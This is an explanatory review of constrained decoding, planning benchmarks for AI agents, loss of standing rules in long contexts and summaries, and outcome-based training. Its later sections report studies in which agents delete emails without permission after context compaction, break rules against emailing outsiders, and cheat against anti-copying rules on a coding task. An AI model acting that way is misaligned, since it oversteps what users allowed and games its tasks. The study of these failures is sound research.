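Most of the gain comes from using more particles. With eight particles, the helper leads ordinary masking by about ten of the 500 test questions, which could be chance. The effect of the guarantee is clearer in a test on function calls in JSON, where ordinary masking with 16 particles produced valid output 95.4% of the time and both other methods did so 100% of the time. Limit-aware masking slowed generation by 10%, while the helper made it 3 to 10 times slower, depending on the helper's size.

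Sun and Meel's method, NFA-LM, handles automata in which a token can lead to several states. It estimates the helper's output from random samples instead of counting every valid ending, with a proven bound on the error and a running time that grows only polynomially. They tested it on 500 sentence-writing tasks with awkward rules, such as requiring some keyword to appear on both sides of the word "and". GPT-5.6 Luna graded the quality of the valid outputs from 1 to 4.

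| Method | Rule satisfied | Average time | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no constraint method | 61.2% | 1.9 s | 2.93 |
| Gemma-4-E2B, no constraint method | 45.4% | 1.0 s | 2.70 |
| Gemma-4-E2B with masking | 100% | 2.5 s | 1.84 |
| Gemma-4-E2B with exact helper | 43.4% | 155.6 s | 2.71 |
| Gemma-4-E2B with NFA-LM | 100% | 28.5 s | 2.48 |

The exact helper failed mostly because large automata exceeded the 256-second time limit or the available memory. Its quality score covers only the tasks it finished, so it isn't directly comparable with NFA-LM's. One output shows why masking scored so low. The model wrote a good sentence about an actress curling her hair, then repeated the word "end" 46 times and added the missing keyword only near the length limit. NFA-LM worked the keyword into a natural sentence. NFA-LM's error bound covers how far it differs from the exact helper, but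 not how far the helper differs from the language model.

*Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies a helper to whole plans for household robots. The constraints include preconditions, for example that a dishwasher must be open before a plate goes in. A single automaton tracking both the spelling of each command and the state of the household would have needed 350 million states and 107 terabytes of memory. *Meta-Ctrl* instead uses one automaton for the tokens within a command and another for the sequence of commands, which cuts the memory to 1.6 gigabytes without changing the constraints. The table gives results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters in the VirtualHome simulator.

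| Method | Plan reached the goal | Plan ran to completion |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 21.3% | 23.6% |
| Mask for correct format only | 1.4% | 97.3% |
| Search without a language model | 83.8% | 93.1% |
| Mask for format, preconditions and goals | 81.7% | 87.5% |
| Helper that treats all actions as equally likely | 90.7% | 97.7% |
| Trained helper | 90.4% | 97.7% |

When only the format was enforced, the model tended to write the shortest valid plan, which ran without errors but achieved nothing. The search result shows that most of the success comes from the encoded constraints, because they contain the goal as well as the preconditions.

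The trained helper approximates the exact rule more closely than the one that treats all actions as equally likely, but it did not produce better plans. Yidou-Weng and colleagues explain that some actions the tasks require, such as plugging in an appliance, never occurred in about 100 million tokens of the model's own text. A helper that imitates the model faithfully therefore steers away from necessary steps.

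### Corrections from the parser's state

When the constraint is a grammar, the masking program already runs a parser that tracks the structure of the text so far. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this information to estimate h without a separate model of the language. Its method, SHIM, has the language model write 1,000 texts without constraints, then labels each token by whether the finished text was valid. From these examples, a small predictor learns to estimate the chance of a valid ending given the parser's state, any partly written word and the candidate token. During generation, SHIM multiplies the masked probabilities by this estimate and rescales them. The mask still determines which tokens are possible, so its guarantee remains, but the estimate may be inaccurate.

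In one example, strings have five random bits. A string that starts with 0 must be 00000, while a string that starts with 1 can continue in any way. The 17 valid strings should be equally likely, so 00000 should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives it 1/2 because the first bit is still 0 half the time. SHIM aims to correct the probability of the first bit, since masking is already exact for the remaining bits.

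Özgü and colleagues tested SHIM on 14 small grammars for logical formulas, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They measured each method's distance from the exact distribution by KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. SHIM's simplest full version, a logistic regression, came closer than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars. It took 2.5 seconds per output, against 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp, a method that corrects itself while sampling. The researchers limited ASAp to 100 samples per grammar because it was slow, so it might have come closer to the exact distribution with more. On four database queries, the same version of SHIM beat masking on three and did worse on the fourth, which combined several tables.

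Fitting the predictor takes at most five minutes per grammar, but the method needs the unconstrained model to succeed some of the time. If none of the 1,000 texts is valid, the predictor has no successes to learn from.

### Rules that the text does not settle

All these methods check text, so they can enforce a rule about the world only if a program can decide from the text and facts it already has whether an action complies. Zhang and colleagues extend what a mask can check by updating the grammar during generation. When the model declares a variable, their method adds its name to the list of permitted names, and in a database query the mask allows only columns that exist. On a set of database queries, the method raised the share with correct results from 76% to 100%, but it reduced generation speed by 11% to 18% compared with ordinary grammar masking. They state that this kind of mask cannot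 ensure that the output matches what the user meant, or that a program computes the right thing or ever finishes.

The facts can also be wrong or incomplete. In BEHAVIOR, another household simulator, Yidou-Weng and colleagues' encoded rules rejected 17% of the reference plans. On a real robot arm, all 60 plans satisfied the encoded constraints, but only 51 runs succeeded. The other nine failed because the robot misjudged the scene or failed to grasp an object. The guarantee applies to the situation recorded in the robot's software, so if a closed dishwasher is listed as open, the mask permits loading it.

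The travel assistant has the same problem with its rule against deleting files. A mask can block the delete command, but the command to run a script called `cleanup.py` looks the same whether or not the script deletes anything.

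## What studies find when constraints must hold throughout a plan

A mask can enforce only rules that a program can check as the model writes. The agent has to follow any other rule on its own, and benchmarks measure how often it does. Some give the agent many requirements and score the finished plan as a whole, while others set a standing rule and check whether the agent still follows it many turns later.

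None of the studies below compares versions of the same model trained on different objectives, so none can show that next-token prediction causes a failure. Several change something else, such as whether the model reasons before it acts or whether it still has access to a rule, and those comparisons are better evidence about causes than the scores alone.

### Partial success and whole plans

Suppose a trip has 20 requirements and an agent meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others. About 36% of its plans (0.95²⁰) would meet all 20. To raise that to 90%, the agent would have to meet each requirement about 99.5% of the time.

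This is the compounding formula with requirements in place of steps, and the average again doesn't show how the failures are spread. If every plan breaks exactly one of its 20 requirements, the average is 95%, but no plan is usable. Researchers therefore also report whole-plan accuracy, the share of tasks in which the plan meets every requirement.

### Travel and shopping plans

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 120 travel tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. In a travel task, the agent writes a minute-by-minute schedule for a trip of several days, with itemised costs. It has nine tools for looking up trains, hotels, restaurants and so on in databases of about 7,700 records per task. In a shopping task, the agent has 15 tools and must fill a cart with the right products, often at the lowest total price after coupons.

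The researchers started each task with a simple trip or shopping list and added the user's requirements. They then added obstacles that an agent can discover only by looking things up, such as an attraction closed on the planned day. Finally, they adjusted the database so exactly one best solution remained.

A language model converts the written itinerary into a fixed format, and a program then scores it. The program runs 21 checks in eight practical areas, including opening hours, travel times and costs, and gives an eighth of a point for each area without a mistake. A second score is 1 if the plan meets everything the user asked for and 0 otherwise. The composite score is the average of the two, and whole-plan accuracy counts only plans that are perfect on both.

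The table shows results for travel, including those for Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen-3.5-Plus, which were added to the leaderboard on Qwen's *DeepPlanning* page in March 2026. The last column shows what whole-plan accuracy would be if failures were independent and equally common in all eight areas. For GPT-5.2 with thinking, that is 0.885⁸ × 0.833 = 0.313.

| Model | Practical areas | All user requirements | Composite | Whole plan | If independent |
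|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 86.1% | 80.3% | 83.2% | 61.5% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 88.5% | 83.3% | 85.8% | 35.0% | 31.3% |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus, no thinking | 83.6% | 79.9% | 81.6% | 26.3% | 19.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-Plus, thinking | 76.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% | 25.0% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, thinking | 79.3% | 70.9% | 75.1% | 22.7% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no thinking | 67.5% | 58.8% | 63.1% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
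| GPT-5.2, no thinking | 54.3% | 29.9% | 42.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

Every model got more whole plans right than would be expected if its mistakes were independent, so mistakes tend to cluster in the same plans. How strongly they cluster greatly affects how many plans are usable. GPT-5.2 has a slightly higher composite score than Claude Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 produced far more plans that someone could follow, so choosing between them by composite score would mean picking the worse travel planner.

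Success in one domain is also a poor predictor of success in the other. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest whole-task accuracy in shopping (61.6%) after the Qwen team corrected some tasks and answers in March, but it got only 5.9% of travel plans right. The leaderboard does not cover the leading models of late 2026.

### What went wrong in the failed plans

Zhang and colleagues labelled the errors in 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking, 80 from travel and 60 from shopping. A run could contain several errors. The agent most often failed to fit the parts of a plan together, with 101 cases in travel and 52 in shopping. It scheduled overlapping activities, repeated the same type of restaurant on a trip that was supposed to be varied, or missed the cheapest combination of products and coupons.

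The agent also overlooked limits the user had not mentioned, 86 times in travel and 21 times in shopping. For example, an agent might try to book four people onto a flight with two seats left. In other runs, the agent never looked up the travel time between places, or it found the right fact but wrote down a different one, such as 150 yuan for a ticket that costs 100.

These labels describe errors in a plan, and the same error can have several causes. Two activities may overlap because the agent never looked up the travel time (missing information), forgot a time it had found, or didn't go back and change an earlier choice (weak search). Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents are poor at checking a whole plan and backtracking. The errors fit that conclusion, but the researchers did not test it, for instance by supplying the missing facts and seeing which errors remained.

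### With and without thinking

Comparing each model with and without thinking is more informative, because its pretraining is the same in both settings. Thinking raised whole-plan accuracy in travel planning from 6.7% to 22.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 0.4% to 35.0% for GPT-5.2. Next-token training may have affected these models in other ways, but it did not prevent these higher scores.

Claude Opus 4.5 made slightly fewer tool calls with thinking (72.9 per task) than without it (79.5), so it did not improve by collecting more information. The gain better fits the explanation that models fail because of weak search, since a model that writes out its reasoning can compare and revise options before it commits to a plan. But developers also use outcome training to teach models to think this way, and the comparison can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the extra computation.

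Thinking does not always help. Qwen-3.5-Plus scored 1.3 percentage points lower with it, though the difference could be chance. Claude Opus 4.5 gained much less from thinking in shopping than in travel, rising from 46.0% to 51.4% on the corrected shopping scores. In *TREK*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared one reasoning model with a similar model that answers directly, and the reasoning model did worse. They caution that the two were different versions, so something other than reasoning may explain the result.

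### When one requirement causes most failures

TREK is a newer travel benchmark with 800 tasks in an invented but consistent world of 375 cities. In 267 of the tasks the trip is impossible, and the agent should say so and give the right reason. The other 533 are solvable, and each comes with a reference plan that gets full marks from the scoring program. The program checks nine aspects of each plan without using a language model as a judge.

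The best of 15 agents, GPT-5.6, got everything right on 46.2% of the solvable trips. The median agent managed 6.6% and the worst 0%.

GPT-5.6 failed mainly on one of the nine aspects, the traveller's unstated needs, which it passed only 46.3% of the time. It passed each of the other eight at least 86.7% of the time, so its failures did not come from many small risks adding up, as in the example with 20 requirements. The benchmark has 13 types of traveller, such as people with children or elderly people, and a fixed list of the facilities each type needs. The request doesn't state these facilities, so the agent has to infer them. An agent could plan very well and still fail here because its idea of what an elderly traveller needs differs from the benchmark's list.

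Weaker agents failed much more often. On 93.8% of tasks, the worst agent's plan did not give the traveller enough time to get from one place to the next, compared with 13.3% for the best agent. Using more tokens did not reliably improve results. According to Qi and colleagues, GPT-5.6 used the fewest tokens per task among the top-scoring agents, while several weak models used five to seven times as many.

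### Constraints that appear one at a time

People rarely list all their requirements in advance. A traveller may mention that they can't sleep on night buses only after the assistant suggests one. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. Each task has two kinds of hidden constraints. World constraints limit what is available ("there is no iron at home"), and user constraints express preferences, such as a worry about tools that get very hot. At the middle level of difficulty, a task has about 20 world constraints and 22 user constraints.

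The agent proposes a plan, learns which hidden constraints the plan breaks, and tries again. The attempt fails if the agent reaches the turn limit or if two plans in a row break only constraints it already knows about. Language models check the constraints and grade the plan from 1 to 5 on whether the tools are available and whether the plan is physically plausible, would achieve the goal, and is safe. A plan needs at least 4 on each of these to count as correct.

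| Model | Final plan broke no constraint | Final plan was also good enough |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.3% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.2% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.1% | 17.9% |

Most models could produce a plan that met every constraint, but many of those plans would not have worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at meeting constraints, but more than half of its valid plans fell short on quality. Its average grade for achieving the goal was 4.06, just above the pass mark, so slightly more lenient judges might have given it a much higher score.

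The ten models also broke constraints already revealed to them, on average 0.5 times per task for user constraints and 0.3 times for world constraints. About 18% of tasks ended early because the agent kept repeating such mistakes. To test whether forgetting caused this, Liu and colleagues gave four models a list of all the constraints revealed so far at every turn. The share of valid plans rose, typically by 5% to 15%, but the share of correct plans rose by less than 3% for three of the four models. Forgetting therefore explains some of the broken constraints but very little of the overall failure. The models mostly had trouble finding a good plan that satisfied the constraints.

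A second experiment supports the same conclusion. When the researchers told the models which grades had been too low and let them revise their plans, correct plans became about 10% more common. But the share of plans that respected every constraint fell by roughly 20% for two proprietary models and 40% for two open ones. The models fixed the reported faults but introduced others, as one would expect from a search that considers one requirement at a time.

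GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, the most accurate models, also ran into the most new constraints per turn. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models try more varied plans. Trying varied plans is harmless when a plan is only a proposal, but an agent that acts immediately would discover a hard constraint only by breaking it.

### Space missions

Agents do much better on some problems with far more demanding constraints. *AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an updated and renamed version of AstroReason-Bench, tested five agents on seven kinds of space-mission problem. One requires scheduling 20 to 28 satellites to carry out up to 1,970 observation tasks in 12 hours. A program recalculates each plan's geometry, timing and resources, and a single violation makes the plan invalid and its score zero.

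Two of the five agents, those running GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, produced valid plans in all 35 test cases. The others produced valid plans in 34 cases (DeepSeek V4 Pro), 26 (Claude Opus 4.6) and 23 (MiniMax M2.7). The next table compares the best agent's average score on each kind of problem with the best score from specialised solvers.

| Problem | Best agent | Best solver |
|---|---|---|
| Communication scheduling (SatNet) | 69.5 | 61.6 |
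| Satellites that revisit targets often | 76.5 | 71.0 |
| Relay satellites | 64.9 | 61.8 |
| Choosing photographs (SPOT-5) | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| Earth-observation scheduling | 72.9 | 76.0 |
| Covering a region | 73.2 | 86.4 |
| Stereo images | 68.9 | 96.1 |

The agents beat the solvers on four kinds of problem and came close on a fifth, but each kind had only five cases, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

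These agents had two hours per case. They wrote programs to search for a plan instead of writing it token by token from their own judgement, and they could test drafts with a checking tool. The results therefore show how well a model can turn a description of constraints into working code, but provide little evidence about whether it can keep track of thousands of constraints by itself.

The agents failed at different stages of this work. Kimi K2.6 scored only 0.25 on stereo images even though all its plans were valid, because its individual photographs often did not combine into usable pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes invented its own version of the stereo problem and optimised that. Both agents had misunderstood the task, partly because the documentation was ambiguous about the sign of one angle. MiniMax M2.7 often understood enough to produce a valid plan but accepted relay plans that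 served no one, which is consistent with weak search.

### Older benchmarks

TravelPlanner (2024) is one of two older benchmarks largely responsible for the view that language models can't plan. Models must plan a trip of several days that satisfies common-sense rules and the user's requirements. GPT-4-Turbo satisfied all of them in 0.6% of tasks. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) reports 1.5% for GPT-4.1 and 9.0% for an 8-billion-parameter model trained for the study with reinforcement learning on travel planning. GPT-4.1 passed 75.1% of the individual common-sense checks, but only 5.7% of its plans passed all of them. None of these models is close to the frontier of 2026, and the scores are for agents without a separate solver. Adding a solver raises scores considerably.

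PlanBench (2023) tests models on classical planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages. The model has to list the actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal, and one impossible action invalidates the whole plan. Early models did badly. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% on four sets of these puzzles without an outside planner, while GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%.

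*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) tested models on 360 newly created problems that they could not have seen in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the best conventional planning program solved 234, and GPT-3.5 solved none. The models did worse when arbitrary names replaced all the meaningful ones, although Gemini 3.1 Pro still performed about as well as the best planners. Changing the names doesn't change a problem's logic, so the models must rely partly on associations with familiar words. This is consistent with an influence from the training data, but it doesn't show which stage of training is responsible.

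The prompts for these puzzles contain every rule and fact the model needs, whereas a travel-planning agent has to find many of them. This suggests that having to gather information partly explains the low travel-planning scores, but the tasks differ in other ways too.

### Standing rules in long conversations

The benchmarks so far score a finished plan. A rule such as "never delete a file" also has to hold during the work, often long after the user stated it. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) compares two kinds of standing rule: commission rules, which require the model to do something, such as including an incident number in every reply, and omission rules, which forbid something, such as using bullet points.

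The study ran 4,416 trials with 12 models. In each trial, the model helped investigate a fault in a web application. On the second turn, it read a file with three commission rules and five omission rules, all about formatting, so that a program could check them exactly. On turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and the program checked the report against all eight rules. Some trials also loaded 20 irrelevant tool descriptions, about 10,000 tokens, into the conversation.

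Gamage recorded results rule by rule for only four of the models. The table shows how often selected rules held in trials without the extra tools. Almost every figure is based on 30 trials.

| Model and rule | Turn 5 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3: no bullet points | 73% | 53% | 37% | 33% | 27% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3: no code blocks | 100% | 93% | 73% | 77% | 80% | 53% |
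| Mistral Large 3: never write "however" | 100% | 90% | 97% | 97% | 93% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3: include incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5: no bullet points | 60% | 37% | 30% | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5: end with an audit tag | 47% | 23% | 40% | 40% | 43% | 33% |
| Nemotron 120B: no bullet points | 77% | 43% | 43% | 60% | 50% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 31B: no bullet points | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

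The paper's best-known result, a fall in compliance with omission rules from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, comes from the bullet-point rule in Mistral Large 3. Compliance with most of the other omission rules stayed high in the same model. Qwen 3.5 broke a commission rule more often than not at every depth, and Gemma 4 followed all eight rules throughout these trials. The results therefore show that compliance with some prohibitions falls over a conversation in some models, a much narrower finding than the title claims.

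The rule was still in the conversation when the models broke it, so missing information can't explain the failures. Gamage favours the explanation that models pay less attention to the rule as other text accumulates, but could not observe attention directly, and the evidence is mixed. Gamage replaced the tool descriptions with neutral text of similar length in two models, and most or all of the extra failures disappeared, so length alone was not the main cause in those models.

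Other explanations fit too. Once a model has used bullet points, its earlier replies contain them and it may continue the pattern, much like the self-conditioning in the adding task. In the same way, each correct incident number is an example for the next reply. The request for a detailed report also encourages bullet points, so the rule conflicts mildly with the model's usual way of writing a report.

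The two kinds of rule also differ in how many chances a model has to break them. One mention of the incident number satisfies the commission rule for the whole reply, while the bullet-point rule has to hold on every line. If a model breaks the bullet-point rule on 2% of lines, a 10-line reply follows it throughout 82% of the time and a 60-line reply 30% of the time. Gamage did not adjust for the length of replies, so some of the difference between the two kinds of rule may come from the number of chances to break them.

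Gamage proposes repeating the rules at regular intervals or limiting the length of a session, but does not report testing either. For Qwen 3.5, Gamage suggests repeating them at least every 7 turns, which matches the trials without extra tools. That interval would have been far too long in the trials with extra tools, where Qwen 3.5 followed the bullet-point rule only 10% of the time at turn 5.

### Rules lost in a summary

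In very long runs, a rule can disappear from the model's input. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and this limit is called its context window. When a run approaches the limit, the surrounding program usually has a model summarise the work so far, deletes the original text and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. If the summary leaves out a rule, the agent continues without any record of it.

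*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents do something forbidden after context compaction. In one scenario, the agent is told never to email anyone outside the company, works on other things for a while, and then gets a request to send a contract to an outside lawyer. None of the seven models broke the rule in any of the nine scenarios while it was still in view. After compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when they had never received the rule.

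Chen then tested the cause in one model, GLM-5.1. The model never broke the rules in a long conversation that still contained them, so length was not the problem. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that left it out, and 0% of the time after Chen put the rule back into the same summary. This is strong evidence that the missing information caused the violations, although it comes from a single model.

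The summary's author mattered more than the agent. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it continued from its own summaries and in 53% when it continued from DeepSeek's. A DeepSeek agent went from 93% with its own summaries to 13% with GLM's. (Each figure comes from 15 runs.)

Training can protect some rules from this kind of loss. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for rules specific to one organisation, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for rules that models already tend to follow, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Compaction also caused no increase in violations when Chen put the rule in the system message, which the program keeps word for word.

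In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an email agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, but told it not to act until they said so. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, the user sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions.

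When the user repeated the rule in that first message, with the same summary and mailbox, the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions fell from 30 to 13. Missing information therefore explains more than half of the 30. Conflicting instructions may explain some of the rest, since a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam, when the user had only asked for suggestions.

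Across a larger set of tests, the methods that Wang and colleagues evaluated kept an average of only 17% of the rules inserted into long histories. In records of agents using tools, the better methods kept about 90% of rules at 10,000 tokens but far fewer at 100,000. The most effective remedy was to have a small model read each of the user's messages and list any standing rules, then have a program attach the list to the summary. This kept over 90% of the rules. On questions with two possible answers, where guessing would score 50%, it raised the share of answers that followed the rule from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

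Stronger models also lose rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating. The rules banned copying the original, accessing the internet and wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary left out 0.9 of the three rules, the tenth 1.9 and the thirtieth 2.7, although the instructions for writing summaries said to keep constraints. Once a summary drops a rule, later summaries have nothing to restore it from. Part of the rise may also be due to which models needed the most summaries.

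Of the three rules, GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.7 per summary, GPT-5.4 lost 1.8 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.5. The agents' scores on the programming task hardly changed with the number of summaries, so someone who looked only at the scores would not have noticed the loss. Losing the rules did not explain the cheating in these runs, because the agents that cheated had started before the first summary.

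Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. The first summary after users gave instructions kept 81% of those instructions, compared with 17% in the tests with inserted rules. Many of the instructions described the product the user wanted, and summaries lost only 6% of these. They lost 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can often recover product requirements by rereading its own files, whereas an instruction not to touch a certain folder may exist only in the conversation.

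## What outcome training and outside checking add

Developers have two main ways to reduce the failures seen on these benchmarks. They can train a model on the results of its own attempts, which makes good plans more likely. They can also have a separate program check the model's plans, which can rule out some bad ones.

### How a late reward changes an early choice

Outcome training tries to maximise the expected return over runs that the model itself produces:

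J(θ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here θ is the network's weights, and the average is over the runs that a model with those weights would produce, so changing the weights changes which runs occur. Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict further ahead than ordinary pretraining does, but it still scores predictions of existing text.

The travel assistant is choosing between two flights to Porto, and the cheap one lands after the last train to Lisbon has left. Suppose the assistant books the expensive flight 20% of the time, and only half of those trips succeed because it often makes a mistake with the train ticket afterwards. The only reward is 1 for reaching Lisbon on time, so the expected return is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.1.

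The usual way to improve such a policy is the policy gradient. If R is the return of a whole run, then

∇J = E[R × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)]

The sum covers every action in the run, including the first. When a trip succeeds, training raises the probability of the flight booking and every later action, even though the booking itself received no reward.

Most methods reduce noise by comparing the return with what the model could expect anyway. Park and Kwon (2026), in *Multi²*, use the standard definitions. Q(s, a) is the expected return after action a in situation s, V(s) is the expected return before the choice, and the advantage is

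A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The expensive flight has an advantage of 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and the cheap one an advantage of 0 − 0.1 = −0.1.

To compare this with pretraining, let ℓ be the model's score for the expensive flight minus its score for the cheap one, and let p be the probability of the expensive flight. The gradient moves ℓ by an amount proportional to

- q − p in pretraining, where q is the share of training texts that continue with the expensive flight
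- p(1 − p) × (Q_expensive − Q_cheap) in outcome training, which is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08 here.

Pretraining stops changing ℓ once the model matches the texts, whatever results the two flights lead to. Outcome training makes ℓ depend on those results and keeps raising it as long as the expensive flight leads to better ones. Because the same model also buys the train ticket, Q_expensive rises as the model gets better at buying it. The card-playing model that imitated winners avoided diamonds because it lacked this feedback.

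The factor p(1 − p) also makes learning start very slowly when an action is rare. If the assistant booked the expensive flight only once in a thousand runs, the push would be 0.0005 instead of 0.08.

### Which step earned the reward

A single reward at the end of a run doesn't show which actions earned it, which is known as the credit assignment problem. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2025) uses a simple solution, multi-step GRPO (group-relative policy optimisation), which credits every action with the whole run's reward.

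1. **Attempt.** The model plays a group of complete games from the same starting position.
2. **Score.** A program adds up each game's rewards, including small penalties for badly formatted text.
3. **Compare.** The program subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each game an advantage.
4. **Update.** Training applies that advantage to every token the model wrote in the game. It limits the size of each change and penalises drifting far from the original model.

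Suppose one of four attempts to book a trip succeeds and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. If a failed attempt included the right flight and the wrong train ticket, training on it makes both choices less likely. Over many groups, training still favors the right flight because every successful attempt includes it, but the signal is noisy.

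If all four attempts fail, they get the same score, and the model learns nothing from them. When the chance of success is one in a thousand, even a group of 100 attempts contains a success only about 10% of the time.

Dilkes and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model eight times on each of two games. In Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a 4-by-4 grid without falling into a hole, the average reward rose from −0.16 to 0.57. A 72-billion-parameter model without this training scored 0.38. In Snake, the average rose from −2.61 to −1.49, but results depended heavily on chance, and the best of the eight runs reached 0.45. A conventional network trained only on Snake scored 4.58. The researchers suspect that the language model explored too little and that crediting every step equally weakened the training signal.

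A more precise method estimates the value of intermediate situations. In the Porto example, the expected return is 0.1 before any booking and 0.5 after booking the expensive flight. A second network that had learned these values could credit the booking with 0.4 at once, whatever happened with the train. Park and Kwon use this method to train the part of their agent that carries out actions. Another part, trained by imitation, gives it a series of nearby sub-goals, which shortens the wait for a reward.

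A language model can also assign credit to individual decisions. In *Think Twice, Act Once*, Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a conventional controller for simulated power grids with more than 60,000 possible actions. During training, a language model reviewed whole runs and raised or lowered the rewards for key decisions by one of four fixed amounts. The controller then ran without the language model, which would have been too slow for real-time control.

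Developers can also give partial credit to plans that fail. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) gave a valid plan a reward of 1 and scored any other plan by its longest unbroken match with a reference plan. If the reference is A, B, C, D, E, F, G and the model writes A, B, B, C, E, F, G, the longest match is E, F, G, and the reward is 3/7. Training with this reward raised the share of valid plans by 7% and the share of executable ones by 9% on problems with longer plans than those in training. Fine-tuning on example plans alone had not produced robust planning on such problems.

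### What pretraining has to supply first

Outcome training strengthens behaviour that the model already produces at least occasionally, so its results depend on the model's earlier training. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, tested this by training models from scratch in an artificial world. The model must make a target item by combining basic materials in the right order. The prompt lists the materials but not the recipes, which the model must learn in training. Short tasks take 1 to 5 steps, middle ones 6 to 8, and long ones 9 or more.

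The researchers varied which examples the models saw in pretraining. The table shows the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Pretraining examples | Short tasks | Middle tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short ones | 93.1% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| All short, 5% of middle | 93.8% | 51.9% | 1.3% |
| All short and middle, 5% of long | 91.3% | 47.3% | 11.5% |
| All short and middle, 50% of long | 98.5% | 90.0% | 78.5% |

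Knowing every recipe was not enough for a model to chain recipes together, but a few longer examples helped a lot. Men and colleagues say the 5% of long examples raised success on long tasks from 0% to 11.5%, comparing the third row with a model that saw only short tasks. A model that saw all the short and middle examples, but no long ones, solved 2.7% of long tasks, so adding the long examples raised success from 2.7% to 11.5%.

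These models had no outcome training yet, so pretraining can teach plans of nine or more steps if the data contains enough of them. The average success rate on long tasks was 46 percentage points higher when the examples included the items each step needed and produced than when they listed only the actions.

Men and colleagues found that poor examples did great damage. They mixed good solutions with poor ones in pretraining, then trained the models further in two ways. One was GRPO, which rewarded only success. The other was on-policy distillation, in which the model makes its own attempts and a stronger teacher model supplies target probabilities for every token. The next table gives success rates averaged over short, middle and long tasks.

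| Pretraining examples | Before | GRPO on short tasks | GRPO on long tasks | Distillation on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All good | 79.3% | 79.4% | 79.2% | 78.2% |
| Half good | 26.1% | 36.2% | 38.5% | 41.3% |
| One third good | 15.2% | 22.6% | 13.6% | 33.8% |

When all the examples were good, outcome training added almost nothing. When half were good, it helped considerably. When a third were good, GRPO on long tasks failed because the model almost never solved one, but GRPO on short tasks still helped the same model.

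Distillation succeeded where GRPO failed because it provides feedback at every token, but it needs an excellent teacher. When the teacher knew different recipes for the same items, distillation damaged the student's existing knowledge without fully replacing it. All these percentages come from one invented world, so they are weak evidence of how much data a general-purpose model would need.

### Why a trained policy gives no hard guarantee

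A reward can include a penalty for breaking a rule, but other rewards can outweigh it. Suppose the travel assistant finishes 60% of jobs and never deletes a file if it asks before every change, but finishes 95% and deletes a file in 1% of runs if it works without asking. With a reward of 1 for a finished job and a penalty of λ for a deletion, the expected returns are 0.60 and 0.95 − 0.01λ. Working without asking therefore scores higher for any penalty below 35.

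A developer can raise the penalty for violations, but the penalty affects training only when a violation happens. If a violation occurs once in 10,000 runs, a batch of 100 runs has about a 1% chance of containing one. A very large penalty can also make doing nothing the safest way for the agent to protect its reward.

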